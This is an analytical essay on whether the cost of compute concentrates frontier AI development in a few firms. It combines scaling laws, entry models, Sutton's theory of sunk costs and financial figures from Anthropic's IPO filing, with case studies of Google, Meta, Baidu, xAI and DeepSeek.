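It is still hard to learn how to run a large training job from documents, even when a company tries to write everything down. Meta reported that during 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, the job stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours. Faulty hardware caused most of the stops. Engineers kept the GPUs doing useful work more than 90% of the time because they had software that detected faults and restarted the job quickly. Meta had also published the logbook of an earlier run, in which staff recorded crashes, sudden jumps in the error and their guesses about what to do next. Readers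 can learn from it which problems to expect, but they would need a few hundred GPUs to practise solving them.

Scale also affects how much a new method helps. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, re-examined an estimate that better algorithms had cut the compute needed to reach a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They removed the main innovations one at a time from small models and could explain a factor of less than 10. According to the published literature, innovations they had not tested added less than another factor of 10, which left most of the improvement unexplained.

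They found much of it when they compared transformers with the older word-by-word networks at several sizes. Suppose the older network's avoidable error falls in proportion to *C*^(−*a*), where *C* is the training compute, and the transformer's falls in proportion to *C*^(−*b*), with *b* larger than *a*. To match a transformer trained with compute *C*, the older network needs more compute by a factor of

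*k* *C*^(*b*/*a* − 1),

where *k* is a constant. If *b*/*a* were 1.25, for example, the transformer's advantage would grow tenfold each time the compute grew 10,000-fold. With this effect included, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a factor of 6,930, most of it from the change to transformers. They extrapolated from experiments much smaller than a frontier training run, so the exact figure is uncertain.

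If they are right, Google's 2017 paper gave everyone the same idea but mostly benefited organisations that already had compute or could raise the money for it. A student with one GPU got a moderately better network, while a company with thousands of GPUs got an enormous saving. This would also help explain why the transformer's inventors did not take the lead with them to their start-ups.

Small laboratories can still make discoveries, however. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated the compute used to develop 36 innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3 model. Researchers could have developed about half of them on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, which many universities can afford. The compute needed for the more demanding innovations had been doubling every year.

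## Do the costs of compute make concentration inevitable?

Researchers can still find new methods using eight GPUs, but a company that wants to sell a frontier model has to pay to train one at full size. This cost limits the frontier to a few developers only if the market is too small for more of them to recover it, and if nobody can avoid it by copying, borrowing or renting. There is good evidence that the cost is large and rising, but it is much more doubtful that nobody can avoid it.

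### What ten times the compute buys

A scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a model's error to its size, its data and its training compute. Kaplan and colleagues published the best-known early ones at OpenAI in 2020, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Four of the ten authors, including Dario Amodei, later helped found Anthropic. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and fitted the formula

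*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

*L* is the model's average error when it predicts the next token, or small piece of text. *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. *E* is the error that even a perfect model would make, because text is not fully predictable. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the constants from their experiments as *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Training takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations.

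Under this formula, the best way to use ten times the compute is to make the model about 2.8 times larger and train it on about 3.5 times as much text. That cuts the avoidable error, the part above *E*, by 30%. Starting from a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, total error falls from 1.94 to 1.86. Halving the avoidable error takes about 90 times the compute. Researchers at Epoch AI later refitted the data and got different constants, under which ten times the compute cuts avoidable error by about a third.

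These returns diminish steeply, so the scaling law alone doesn't show that a developer should spend more. That depends on what customers will pay for a lower error, which the law leaves out. The law also covers only training on text, and developers now spend heavily on reinforcement learning too.

### What a frontier developer pays for

In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that GPT-4's final training run cost about $40 million, while the hardware it ran on cost about $800 million to buy. They charged the run only for the value the chips lost during the run, assuming that chips lose about 28% of their value each year as better ones come out. On this measure, the cost of a frontier run had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a plausible range of 2.0 to 2.9. If that continued, the largest run would cost about $1 billion by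 the start of 2027.

The leading developers don't publish the cost of individual runs, so outsiders can't easily check the projection. Cottier and colleagues put the compute for a whole project, including experiments and failed attempts, at 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run alone. They also found that researchers and engineers, including their stock, accounted for 29% to 49% of development costs for the four models they studied in detail. Compute may take a larger share now. Buntz (2026) reports in *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* that an Nvidia vice president said his team's compute cost far more than its employees.

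Anthropic's prospectus lets us separate the cost of serving customers from its other costs. The split below comes from *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), which had to estimate some of it.

| Anthropic, billions of dollars | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 |
| Compute for paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
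| Compute for free users, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Compute for training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 |

A small developer with few customers spends little on running its models for them. But unless it had better methods, it would need to spend as much as Anthropic on training and research to build an equally good model. Anthropic spent $5.93 billion on training and research in six months, not including salaries, which is about six times the projected cost of one training run.

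Spending on compute is rising fast. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year.

Published totals for what Anthropic has promised to spend vary widely. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives one of the lower ones. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (IBTimes UK, 2026) cites a Reuters figure of at least $518 billion and a MarketWatch figure of up to $807 billion, and explains that the two figures rest on different documents and different kinds of promise. The first public version of the prospectus left the total blank, so reporters added up contracts, some of which state a minimum and others a maximum. The later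 figure of $895.4 billion came from the prospectus itself.

The clearest recent price for a single large cluster comes from podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, which cites reports that Google pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, or about $8,200 per GPU per month. The cluster has 22 times as many GPUs as OpenAI hoped to have in 2017, and each is far more powerful.

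The companies that build most of the data centres spend far more still. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) puts the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier. Analysts expect them to spend well over $1 trillion in 2027. In the first nine months of 2026, the five companies' capital spending equalled 2.3% of US economic output, a larger share than the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme ever took.

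### How a fixed cost limits entry

A high cost doesn't by itself keep firms out, because a large enough market can repay it many times over. A standard economic model relates cost to market size. In it, *n* identical firms sell the same product, and each chooses how much to produce. The price *P* falls linearly as total output *Q* rises, so *P* = *a* − *bQ*. Each unit costs *c* to produce, and each firm also pays a fixed cost *F* however much it sells.

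A firm that produces more sells more units but lowers the price of all of them. Each firm therefore expands until the two effects cancel out, given what the others are producing. At that point each firm produces (*a* − *c*)/[*b*(*n* + 1)] units, and the price is (*a* − *c*)/(*n* + 1) above the cost of a unit. Multiplying these gives each firm's earnings before its fixed cost:

*M*/(*n* + 1)², where *M* = (*a* − *c*)²/*b*.

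*M* summarises the size of the market, and is four times what a monopolist would earn. Firms keep entering as long as these earnings exceed *F*. Entry stops when they are equal, which happens at

*n* = √(*M*/*F*) − 1.

The numbers in this table are illustrative and don't describe any actual market.

| Market size, *M* | Fixed cost of each firm, *F* | Firms that survive | Fixed costs of all firms together |
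|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 19 | 19 |
| 400 | 25 | 3 | 75 |
| 1,600 | 25 | 7 | 175 |
| 1,600 | 100 | 3 | 300 |

When the fixed cost rises from 1 to 25, 16 of the 19 firms have to leave. If the market then quadruples in size, only four more can enter, because each entrant takes customers from the others and pushes down the price. If the fixed cost quadruples along with the market, no more firms can enter.

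In this model the last firm to enter just breaks even, and Anthropic isn't far from breaking even. It made an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026 and a profit of almost $1 billion in the second quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). If one of the two leading developers only just covers its costs, there may be little room for another of the same size. But Anthropic is growing very quickly and pays now for models that it will sell later, so its current profits probably understate what the market could support.

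The number of developers that can survive also depends on how they compete. If customers saw no difference between models and developers competed purely on price, the price would fall to the cost of serving the model, and a second developer could never recover its training costs. Even a huge market would then have only one developer. More can survive if customers prefer different models for different jobs, or if developers have too little compute to serve everyone who wants to buy.

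### When rivals choose how much to spend

The model treats the fixed cost of training a frontier model as given, like the cost of building a plant of a standard size. But a developer chooses how much to spend, and it can always try to win customers by outspending its rivals. The economist John Sutton called such costs endogenous sunk costs. They are endogenous because competition determines their size, and sunk because a firm can't get the money back if it leaves the market.

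In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), Sutton compared 20 food and drink industries in six countries. Makers of salt and sugar compete mostly on price. In those industries, larger countries had room for more firms, and the biggest firms had smaller market shares. Makers of frozen food and breakfast cereal can also attract customers by advertising. A successful brand is worth more in a larger market, so each firm spends more on advertising, and a few firms can hold most of the market however large it becomes.

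A simplified version of Sutton's model shows why. Suppose customers buy whatever gives them the most quality per dollar, and a firm that wants to multiply its quality by *x* has to multiply its spending by *x*^θ. Firms choose their quality before they compete, and enter until they break even. The number of firms then satisfies

*n* + 1/*n* = 2 + θ/2.

Market size doesn't appear in this formula. If θ is 8/3, which means doubling quality costs a little over six times as much, three firms survive in a market of any size. When the market doubles, each of the three doubles its spending to keep up with the others, which leaves no profit for a fourth.

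We can roughly estimate θ from the scaling law. Suppose customers will pay twice as much for a model with half the avoidable error, which takes about 90 times the compute. Then θ is about 6.5, and five firms survive. If customers will pay four times as much for the same improvement, only three survive. Nobody has measured what customers would pay, so these numbers are illustrative too. But they show that diminishing returns to compute work against concentration, because rivals have less reason to outspend one another. The costs of compute leave very few firms at the frontier only if customers value small improvements highly, as Noah Smith thinks they do in cybersecurity.

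Anthropic's accounts only partly fit Sutton's theory. From the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, its spending on compute for training, research and internal use rose about fivefold, while its revenue rose 14-fold. That spending fell from 103% of revenue to 36%, which suggests that the market grew faster than the cost of competing in it. Sutton would expect developers to spend the extra revenue on better models before long, and they seem to be doing so. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver, more than twice its annualized second-quarter revenue. Some of that compute will serve customers, but Anthropic doesn't say how much.

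Some industries spend heavily on research without becoming concentrated. In *Technology and Market Structure* (1998), Sutton discussed makers of flowmeters, which measure how fast a liquid or gas moves through a pipe. They spend a lot on research, but many firms survive because different uses need different kinds of meter, so a firm that outspends everyone on one kind doesn't win the customers for the others.

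Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, point out that one frontier model can do many kinds of work, so its developer can spread the training costs over many markets. They describe competition between developers as fierce, but think these economies of scale and scope could make the market more concentrated later. They also worry that the market might tip towards a single firm, and that companies that own both models and the infrastructure that supports them could disadvantage other developers.

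### Can anyone avoid the cost?

The cost of building a model of a given quality falls every year. Better algorithms cut the compute needed by an estimated factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 per year. Computing power per dollar also grows about 1.4 times a year, at the rate Cottier and colleagues used. If both trends hold, a developer could match a $1 billion model three years later for about $25 million. But if the cost of the most expensive training run keeps growing 2.4 times a year, it would reach about $14 billion by then. Smaller developers may also gain less from better algorithms than large ones, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer.

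Catching up in this way doesn't add anyone to the frontier, and it may reduce the number of developers there. Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* (2026) cites a September survey of 200 companies in which open-weight models accounted for over a third of the tokens used, up from 23% a year before. When customers settle for a cheaper model, frontier developers earn less (a smaller *M* in the entry model), but building the best model still costs the same.

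Raising money has been easier than OpenAI's founders feared in 2018. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that by October 2026 Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. Its share sale in November was then the largest ever, ahead of the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A company that didn't exist six years ago can evidently pay for frontier compute without profits from an older business.

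This is strong evidence against the idea that only the incumbents can afford the frontier. It is much weaker evidence about how many developers there can be, because the entry model already assumes that any firm can borrow whatever it expects to earn back. Investors have no reason to finance a tenth developer if they expect only three to earn back their costs. There are also limits to how much investors will provide. OpenAI raised $11 billion in its latest round after hoping for $30 billion, according to Understanding AI.

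Renting chips also lowers the barrier, because a newcomer in 2023 could in principle have trained a model like GPT-4 without buying $800 million of hardware. Cottier and colleagues found that cloud rental prices gave training costs about twice as high as their own estimates on average, which would put GPT-4's final training run at roughly $80 million. Renting is also less risky, because a company that gives up isn't left owning ageing chips.

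Large customers rarely get such flexible terms. IBTimes UK says Reuters found that Anthropic would have to pay about 80% of the $518 billion whether or not it used the compute. One exception is its SpaceX contract, which costs about $3.1 billion a month. Anthropic can leave it from early 2027 with 90 days' notice, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026). Developers also need big, secure blocks of chips, and Dwarkesh estimates that Google pays SpaceX about twice the spot price, the price of renting GPUs at short notice. The spot price had risen by over 40% since February.

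Rents may also rise if the leaders earn more from each GPU, because they can then outbid newcomers for it. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. In an extreme case described by Dwarkesh, a GPU that could do the work of a good software engineer would be worth more than $250,000 a year in rent, about 15 times the current spot price. He adds that millions of extra engineers would make each one less valuable, so the actual increase would be smaller. Even so, renting helps newcomers less when the leaders are short of chips, as they are now. Anthropic is moving towards buying its own chips and installing them in rented data centres.

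Governments could pay some of the fixed cost. In the entry model with *M* = 400 and *F* = 25, subsidizing three quarters of each firm's fixed cost would raise the number of firms from three to seven. But if firms compete by outspending one another, they may respond by training bigger models. Public projects have also been small so far. Besiroglu and colleagues report that the largest self-supervised model from an academic-led team, trained on a US national laboratory's supercomputers, used less than 1% as much compute as industry's largest. They support public computing mainly for work that companies neglect, such as safety research, and warn against expanding access without regard to the risks.

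Competition authorities could try to increase the number of developers by splitting one of the three firms in the same example into two. Each of the four would then earn 16 and pay a fixed cost of 25, so one would eventually have to leave or merge. A break-up would last only if the fixed cost also fell or the market grew.

Enforcement could have more effect on who influences the developers. In *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, Sharma (2026) argues that the authorities should make large technology companies unwind their stakes in developers like OpenAI and Anthropic, partly so that one company's failure doesn't bring down the others. This would address some of the FTC staff's concerns about cloud partnerships, but it would take away a source of money that both developers relied on when they were small. It also wouldn't end their dependence on those companies,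 since almost half of Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 came from sales through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses.

### Four possible markets and a possible bust

The answer depends on how much it costs to build a model and how much customers care which one they use, so it could change. In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) combines these two variables into four scenarios for European policymakers, but doesn't predict that any one of them will happen.

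| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Capital needed to build one | Who does well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Companies that build applications |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Owners of infrastructure |
| Specialized Frontiers | Only for general tasks | Low | Companies with their own data on a particular industry |
| Big AI | No | High | Frontier developers and large technology companies |

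In the Big AI and Brent Crude AI scenarios, models are expensive to build and only a few companies remain at the frontier. In Specialized Frontiers, developers compete separately for each kind of customer, as in the market for flowmeters. But Gahntz expects chip and compute suppliers to do well in all four scenarios, so even a market with many model developers could depend on a few companies for hardware.

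The evidence from 2026 fits Big AI best, with some signs of Brent Crude AI. Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to serve its customers, up from 12 cents a year earlier. Customers would be unlikely to pay so far above cost if they thought a cheaper model was just as good. But part of that margin may come from scarcity, because Anthropic says demand has consistently exceeded its supply of compute. Price competition could be much harsher once enough new data centres open. The growing use of open-weight models also suggests that many customers don't need the best models.

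Anyone who builds data centres now is betting that this demand will last. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission under Barack Obama, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that if it doesn't, the dominant companies could absorb their weaker rivals, much as happened with the railways, unless regulators act first. After the financial panic of 1893, railways that owned about a quarter of American track went bankrupt, and bankers such as J. P. Morgan reorganised many of them into larger systems. Mint's *Meta’s Manus purchase fits a pattern of global AI industry consolidation* (2026) similarly predicts that the technology giants could buy AI start-ups cheaply or take them over through licensing-and-hiring deals.

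This reasoning is sound but incomplete. A developer with large debts and fixed contracts can fail even if its models earn more than they cost to run, and the likeliest buyers are companies with income from other businesses. But those companies are less secure than they were. Understanding AI reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle all now spend more on capital projects than their operations bring in, a first for Google as a public company. They could cut that spending in a crisis, whereas Anthropic can't easily leave most of its contracts.

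A bust could also help newcomers by making chips cheap. After the telecommunications crash of 2001, internet companies could rent fibre-optic cable for much less than it had cost to lay. AI chips lose value faster than cable, so a newcomer would have to move quickly and find investors just after many had lost money.

### How many, and which ones

The theory fairly clearly predicts that there will be only a handful of frontier developers, no matter how large the market becomes, if customers will pay much more for a better model and the same model can serve most of them. There would probably have been only a handful even if every researcher hired in 2012–2015 had stayed at a university. But concentration isn't inevitable, because the prediction would no longer hold if most customers became satisfied with cheap models, or if different industries came to need different ones.

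The theory doesn't predict which companies survive, just as Arthur's model of competing technologies doesn't predict which technology wins. Suppose eight companies could each have raised the money, but the market has room for only three. There are 56 possible groups of three, and in a model with identical firms nothing favours one group over another. The outcome would depend on which companies entered first, which kept their investors' confidence and which had cash in a bad year.

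The early hiring could have made a difference because real firms aren't identical. A team that can build the same model with half the compute has half the compute bill, so it can survive in a market where less skilled rivals lose money. The quality of a firm's team may help determine which firms stay, although compute costs determine how many can.

Spending alone doesn't make concentration inevitable. Of the five companies behind the $230 billion in quarterly capital spending, only Google has set a record on Epoch AI's index. Much of the other four's spending goes on data centres for customers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, but Meta and Microsoft have also spent heavily on their own models.

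## Which early buyers fell behind, and who caught up without early hires?

If early hiring locked in the leaders, the companies that recruited in 2012–2015 should be ahead today, whereas the biggest spenders on compute should lead if compute alone decides the outcome. The table compares 12 developers on early hiring and compute spending. Early hires include only people a company employed itself by the end of 2015.

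| Developer | Early talent | Capital and compute | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | DNNresearch, DeepMind and its own Brain group | Its own profits, chips and data centres | At or just behind the frontier |
| Meta | LeCun's laboratory, from 2013 | Its own profits; among the largest buyers of chips | Behind the three leaders |
| Baidu | Ng's laboratory, from 2014 | Its own profits, but US export controls limit its chips | Well behind |
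| Microsoft | A large research laboratory | Its own profits; one of the largest clouds | No leading model of its own; OpenAI's partner |
| Amazon | Few well-known researchers | Its own profits; the largest cloud | No leading model of its own; Anthropic's investor |
| Apple | Few well-known researchers | Enormous profits, but few AI data centres | Relies on Google's Gemini |
| OpenAI | Sutskever, from December 2015 | Investors; mostly rented compute | At the frontier |
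| Anthropic | None; founded in 2021 | Investors; mostly rented compute | At the frontier |
| xAI | None; founded in 2023 | Musk and investors; its own data centres | Near the frontier in 2025, now behind |
| Mistral | None; founded in 2023 | Investors; small by frontier standards | Behind the best Chinese open-weight models |
| DeepSeek | None; founded in 2023 | A hedge fund; export controls limit its chips | Months behind |
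| Moonshot AI | None; founded in 2023 | Chinese investors; export controls limit its chips | Months behind |

Of the four incumbents that hired early, only Google is near the top of frontier AI. Google is also the only one near the top among the four companies that spend the most on data centres (Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta). Early hiring alone or data-centre spending alone would therefore correctly predict Google's position, but not those of the other three companies in each group.

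The leading group is less clearly separated from the rest than it appears in the table. On 6 October, Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* listed scores of 69% for the best Google model it had tested, 67% for Anthropic's, 63% for OpenAI's, 58% for Meta's and 55% for xAI's. Meta trailed OpenAI by five points, less than the six-point gap between OpenAI and Google.

### How Google lost the lead

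Google researchers invented the transformer. Most of the inventors had left by 2022, but Google probably still had more computing power than any other AI developer. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas had built a capable chatbot at Google by 2020, but managers would not release it. ChatGPT then caught the company off guard, according to a Reuters report in The Standard.

One explanation is caution. In December 2022 Dean told staff that Google risked its reputation more than a start-up did and had to move more conservatively. His concern proved reasonable two months later, when Google hurried out its Bard chatbot and a factual mistake in an advertisement helped wipe about $100 billion off Alphabet's market value. But Anthropic, a start-up, also held back its first Claude model, which it had finished training by the summer of 2022, and still reached the frontier later. Caution also explains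 only why Google released a chatbot late, not why OpenAI's GPT-4 was better than anything Google could offer in March 2023.

Others point to Google's search revenue, which was $162 billion in 2022, or 57% of Alphabet's total. A chatbot costs more to run than a page of links, and one direct answer leaves less room for advertisements. Google's managers had good reason to worry, but the evidence that this worry changed their decisions is mostly circumstantial. The fear has also proved exaggerated so far. Search revenue rose to $198 billion in 2024, the year Google began putting AI-written answers above its results for most American users.

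The third explanation is that Google had two AI labs working separately, Brain under Dean and DeepMind under Hassabis. Two papers from the spring of 2022 illustrate how this may have hurt Google. In late March, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published their scaling law, along with a model of 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. About a week later, Google researchers published PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters but was trained on only 780 billion tokens.

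Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives an avoidable error of 0.247 for DeepMind's model and 0.234 for PaLM. PaLM used 4.3 times as much compute, but its avoidable error was only 5% lower. For the compute PaLM used, the formula recommends training a model of about 63 billion parameters on 6.7 trillion tokens, which would have given an avoidable error of 0.192, 18% lower than PaLM's.

OpenAI had made the same mistake with GPT-3 in 2020, so having a single laboratory doesn't prevent it. But OpenAI had no sister laboratory working out the answer. Google also used less compute. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about eight times as much as Google had used for PaLM, although the two models were trained within about a year of each other. OpenAI used more even though it was renting its computers and Google had its own.

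The rivalry between the laboratories explains more than the other two factors do, because it bears on both how good Google's models were and when Google released them. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, evidently thought the rivalry was a problem, since he merged the laboratories in April 2023.

### Google's recovery, delay and second recovery

The merged laboratory released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and the industry widely thought it had closed the gap with OpenAI and Anthropic. The gap soon reopened. By May 2026, according to The Standard, Google's leaders were promoting their models' low cost rather than their abilities. Google had planned to release its next flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, in June, but Khaleej Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026) reports that the company abandoned it and announced a larger model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September.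 Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) announced the model's general release two weeks later.

Argon scored nine points higher on Epoch AI's index than Gemini 3.8 Flash had in early September, and Mantell and Stewart called it the closest Google had come to the frontier since February. Flash models are Google's smaller, cheaper line, so the nine-point gap overstates Google's progress in a month.

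Google released three more Gemini 4 models within nine days in November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) independently tested the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. They were less enthusiastic than Google, and thought Neon was an impressive improvement but overrated. They ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first.

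Google has therefore fallen behind and recovered twice. Its size has helped it stay competitive more than it has helped it lead. Google could pay for another attempt out of its profits, whereas a start-up that cancelled its flagship after months of delay might have struggled to raise its next round.

The researchers Google acquired early also had their own aims. People who had worked with Hassabis told Reuters that he often put science ahead of making money for Google, treated a Nobel Prize as a business objective, and had opposed some projects that could have brought in revenue. His allies inside the company rejected this. The anonymous colleagues may be biased against him, but their account gets some support from senior people in Google's cloud business, who welcomed Kavukcuoglu's takeover because they expected him to concentrate more on products. Hassabis won the Nobel Prize for work that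 did little to help Google compete with ChatGPT.

### Meta's early start and second attempt

Facebook opened LeCun's laboratory in December 2013, two years before OpenAI was founded. Its researchers built PyTorch and the first Llama models, which were released in February 2023. By July 2024 the largest Llama 3 model was close to the best closed models on many tests, and anyone could download it.

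After Llama 4 disappointed users in April 2025, Meta made the Scale AI deal, set up a new lab under Alexandr Wang, and a year later replaced Llama with a new model family, Muse. It spent about $72 billion on capital projects in 2025 alone. The best Muse model in Vals AI's October ranking was still about 11 points behind Google's. Meta also offers a low-priced model, Muse Ember, which PYMNTS reports costs $0.10 per million input tokens and is meant to do routine tasks while a larger model plans. Anthropic charges 80 times as much for input to Claude Fable 5.2.

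Meta fell behind despite its money, chips and head start, partly because it lost researchers. Business Insider counted in May 2025 that 11 of the 14 people credited on the first Llama paper had left, several of them for Mistral. LeCun, Meta's most famous early hire, was not working on language models. He thinks they are a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, and he left to pursue a different approach. He may turn out to be right, but hiring him did not commit Meta to the method its rivals used to overtake it.

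LeCun also blames management. He told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the Llama 4 team had "fudged" its test results a little, and that Zuckerberg had then lost confidence in everyone involved. LeCun had just left after a quarrel over Meta's direction, so he wasn't a neutral witness. Still, the company changed its leaders, its laboratory and its models within a year, so it had evidently decided that more chips would not be enough.

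Meta's case is evidence against the claim that early hiring locked in control of frontier AI, and also against the claim that compute alone determines it. That evidence could weaken if Muse catches up, as the new laboratory has had less than 18 months to do so.

### Baidu after Andrew Ng

Baidu is the clearest example of a company that lost an early lead. Kai Yu, who had bid for DNNresearch, left in 2015 to start a company that makes chips for cars. Amodei left the same year, and Ng left in March 2017.

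Some valuable knowledge remained at Baidu for a while. In December 2017, Joel Hestness and colleagues at its Silicon Valley laboratory reported in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* that error in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition fell along a predictable curve as training data grew. OpenAI published its better-known scaling laws just over two years later and was soon training GPT-3, while Baidu made much less of its similar finding.

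In March 2023 Baidu showed Ernie Bot, one of the first rivals to ChatGPT from a large Chinese company. Its chief executive, Robin Li, argued for keeping models closed, but Baidu began releasing the weights of its main models in June 2025. In November 2026 it released a lower-cost model and published that model's weights too, according to PYMNTS.

US export controls have made it hard for Chinese companies to buy the best chips since October 2022. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to China, and 72% to the United States. That could explain why Baidu trails Google. But Baidu also trails other Chinese developers, which face the same controls, so that difference must come from the companies' choices or luck. In October, the Tom's Hardware article *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* listed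 leading open-weight models from Xiaomi, Z.ai (Zhipu's international name), Moonshot and DeepSeek, but none from Baidu.

### xAI's quick rise

Musk founded xAI in March 2023 and staffed it partly with researchers from DeepMind and Google. It raised about $42 billion in equity and debt before SpaceX bought it in February 2026. In 2024 xAI built Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, where it says it installed the first 100,000 GPUs in 122 days. Sutskever had estimated in 2017 that Google Brain had about as many GPUs, though far slower ones.

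In July 2025, a little over two years after xAI was founded, its Grok 4 model briefly took first place on Artificial Analysis's index. So a newcomer with enough money could get near the frontier quickly, at least if it could also recruit experienced people. That makes it hard to argue that the incumbents' head start was insurmountable.

xAI did not stay there. By August 2026, Musk had renamed an engineering group's chat "Sell compute because we can’t compete", according to TechRadar's *Sell compute because we can’t compete*, which relayed a New York Times investigation. In November the head of SpaceX's AI division told employees they were falling behind Anthropic, as IBTimes UK's *Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them* reports from the same investigation.

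Lack of compute was not the reason. Internal documents reportedly show that xAI used less than half of Colossus's capacity in 2025. Some of the unused capacity may have been new equipment that engineers had not yet got working, but the amount suggests that xAI had more computers than its staff could use well. It had also lost senior researchers, including Igor Babuschkin and Jimmy Ba.

SpaceX now rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. The two contracts should bring in at least $46 billion a year once SpaceX delivers all the capacity it has promised, which is more than xAI raised in total as an independent company. SpaceX also held talks over the summer about renting to Microsoft, according to The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm*.

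This is the strongest evidence that compute alone isn't enough. If owning the most chips were enough, Musk would have had no reason to rent them to Anthropic. He reportedly told staff that revenue per GPU mattered more than test scores, and for now Anthropic can evidently earn more from those GPUs than xAI can with Grok. In December 2018 he told OpenAI that it needed billions of dollars a year immediately. At xAI he had that much money, and it got the company near the frontier for about a year.

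### DeepSeek, a hedge fund's laboratory

Liang Wenfeng made his money in finance as a co-founder of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used machine learning to trade shares. By 2021, before the export controls began, High-Flyer was building a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Liang started DeepSeek in 2023 with High-Flyer's money and computers, so it always had plenty of both by a university's standards.

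In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model had taken 2.788 million GPU-hours, which it priced at $2 each, for a total of $5.576 million. That covers the final run on 2,048 chips and the relatively small amount of extra training afterwards. It leaves out earlier research, failed experiments, salaries, data and the purchase of the chips. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) cites experts who put the true cost of compute closer to half a billion dollars.

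The two figures measure different things. A fairer comparison is with GPT-4's final training run, which would have cost roughly $80 million at cloud prices. DeepSeek's cost about a fourteenth of that. But GPT-4 was 21 months older, and the usual yearly gains from better algorithms and cheaper chips alone would have cut the cost to about a ninth. V3 was also a better model than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek beat the trend, but by much less than the headlines suggested.

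DeepSeek's staff are stronger evidence against the lock-in argument than its costs are. Zegart and Johnston used OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, to trace the careers of the researchers credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. Of the 201 whose employers and universities they could identify, 111 had only ever been at Chinese institutions, and 49 had some American affiliation, usually for a single year. In an update covering seven papers, the Hoover Institution (2026) found that 145 of 271 researchers, or 53.5%, had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions.

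The core team looks more international. Only ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers belong to the all-Chinese group. The catalogue may also confuse people who share a name, which would make the team look more international than it is. In 2025 it listed DeepSeek authors at Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka, which seem unlikely employers for people building language models.

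More importantly, the study sorts people by country, while the lock-in argument is about employers. Someone whose whole career was in China could still have learned from an incumbent. Microsoft, for example, has had a research lab in Beijing since 1998, and Daya Guo, one of the main contributors to DeepSeek's R1, did part of his doctoral research there. Such people were probably few, since companies of any kind were a small part of the study's records.

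DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025 and V4 in April 2026, but it no longer leads even the open-weight developers. The October scores on Artificial Analysis's index also allow a comparison with Mistral, whose founders all came from Google or Meta.

| Developer and model | Total parameters | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1.0 trillion | 46 |
| Z.ai GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 45 |
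| Moonshot Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 44 |
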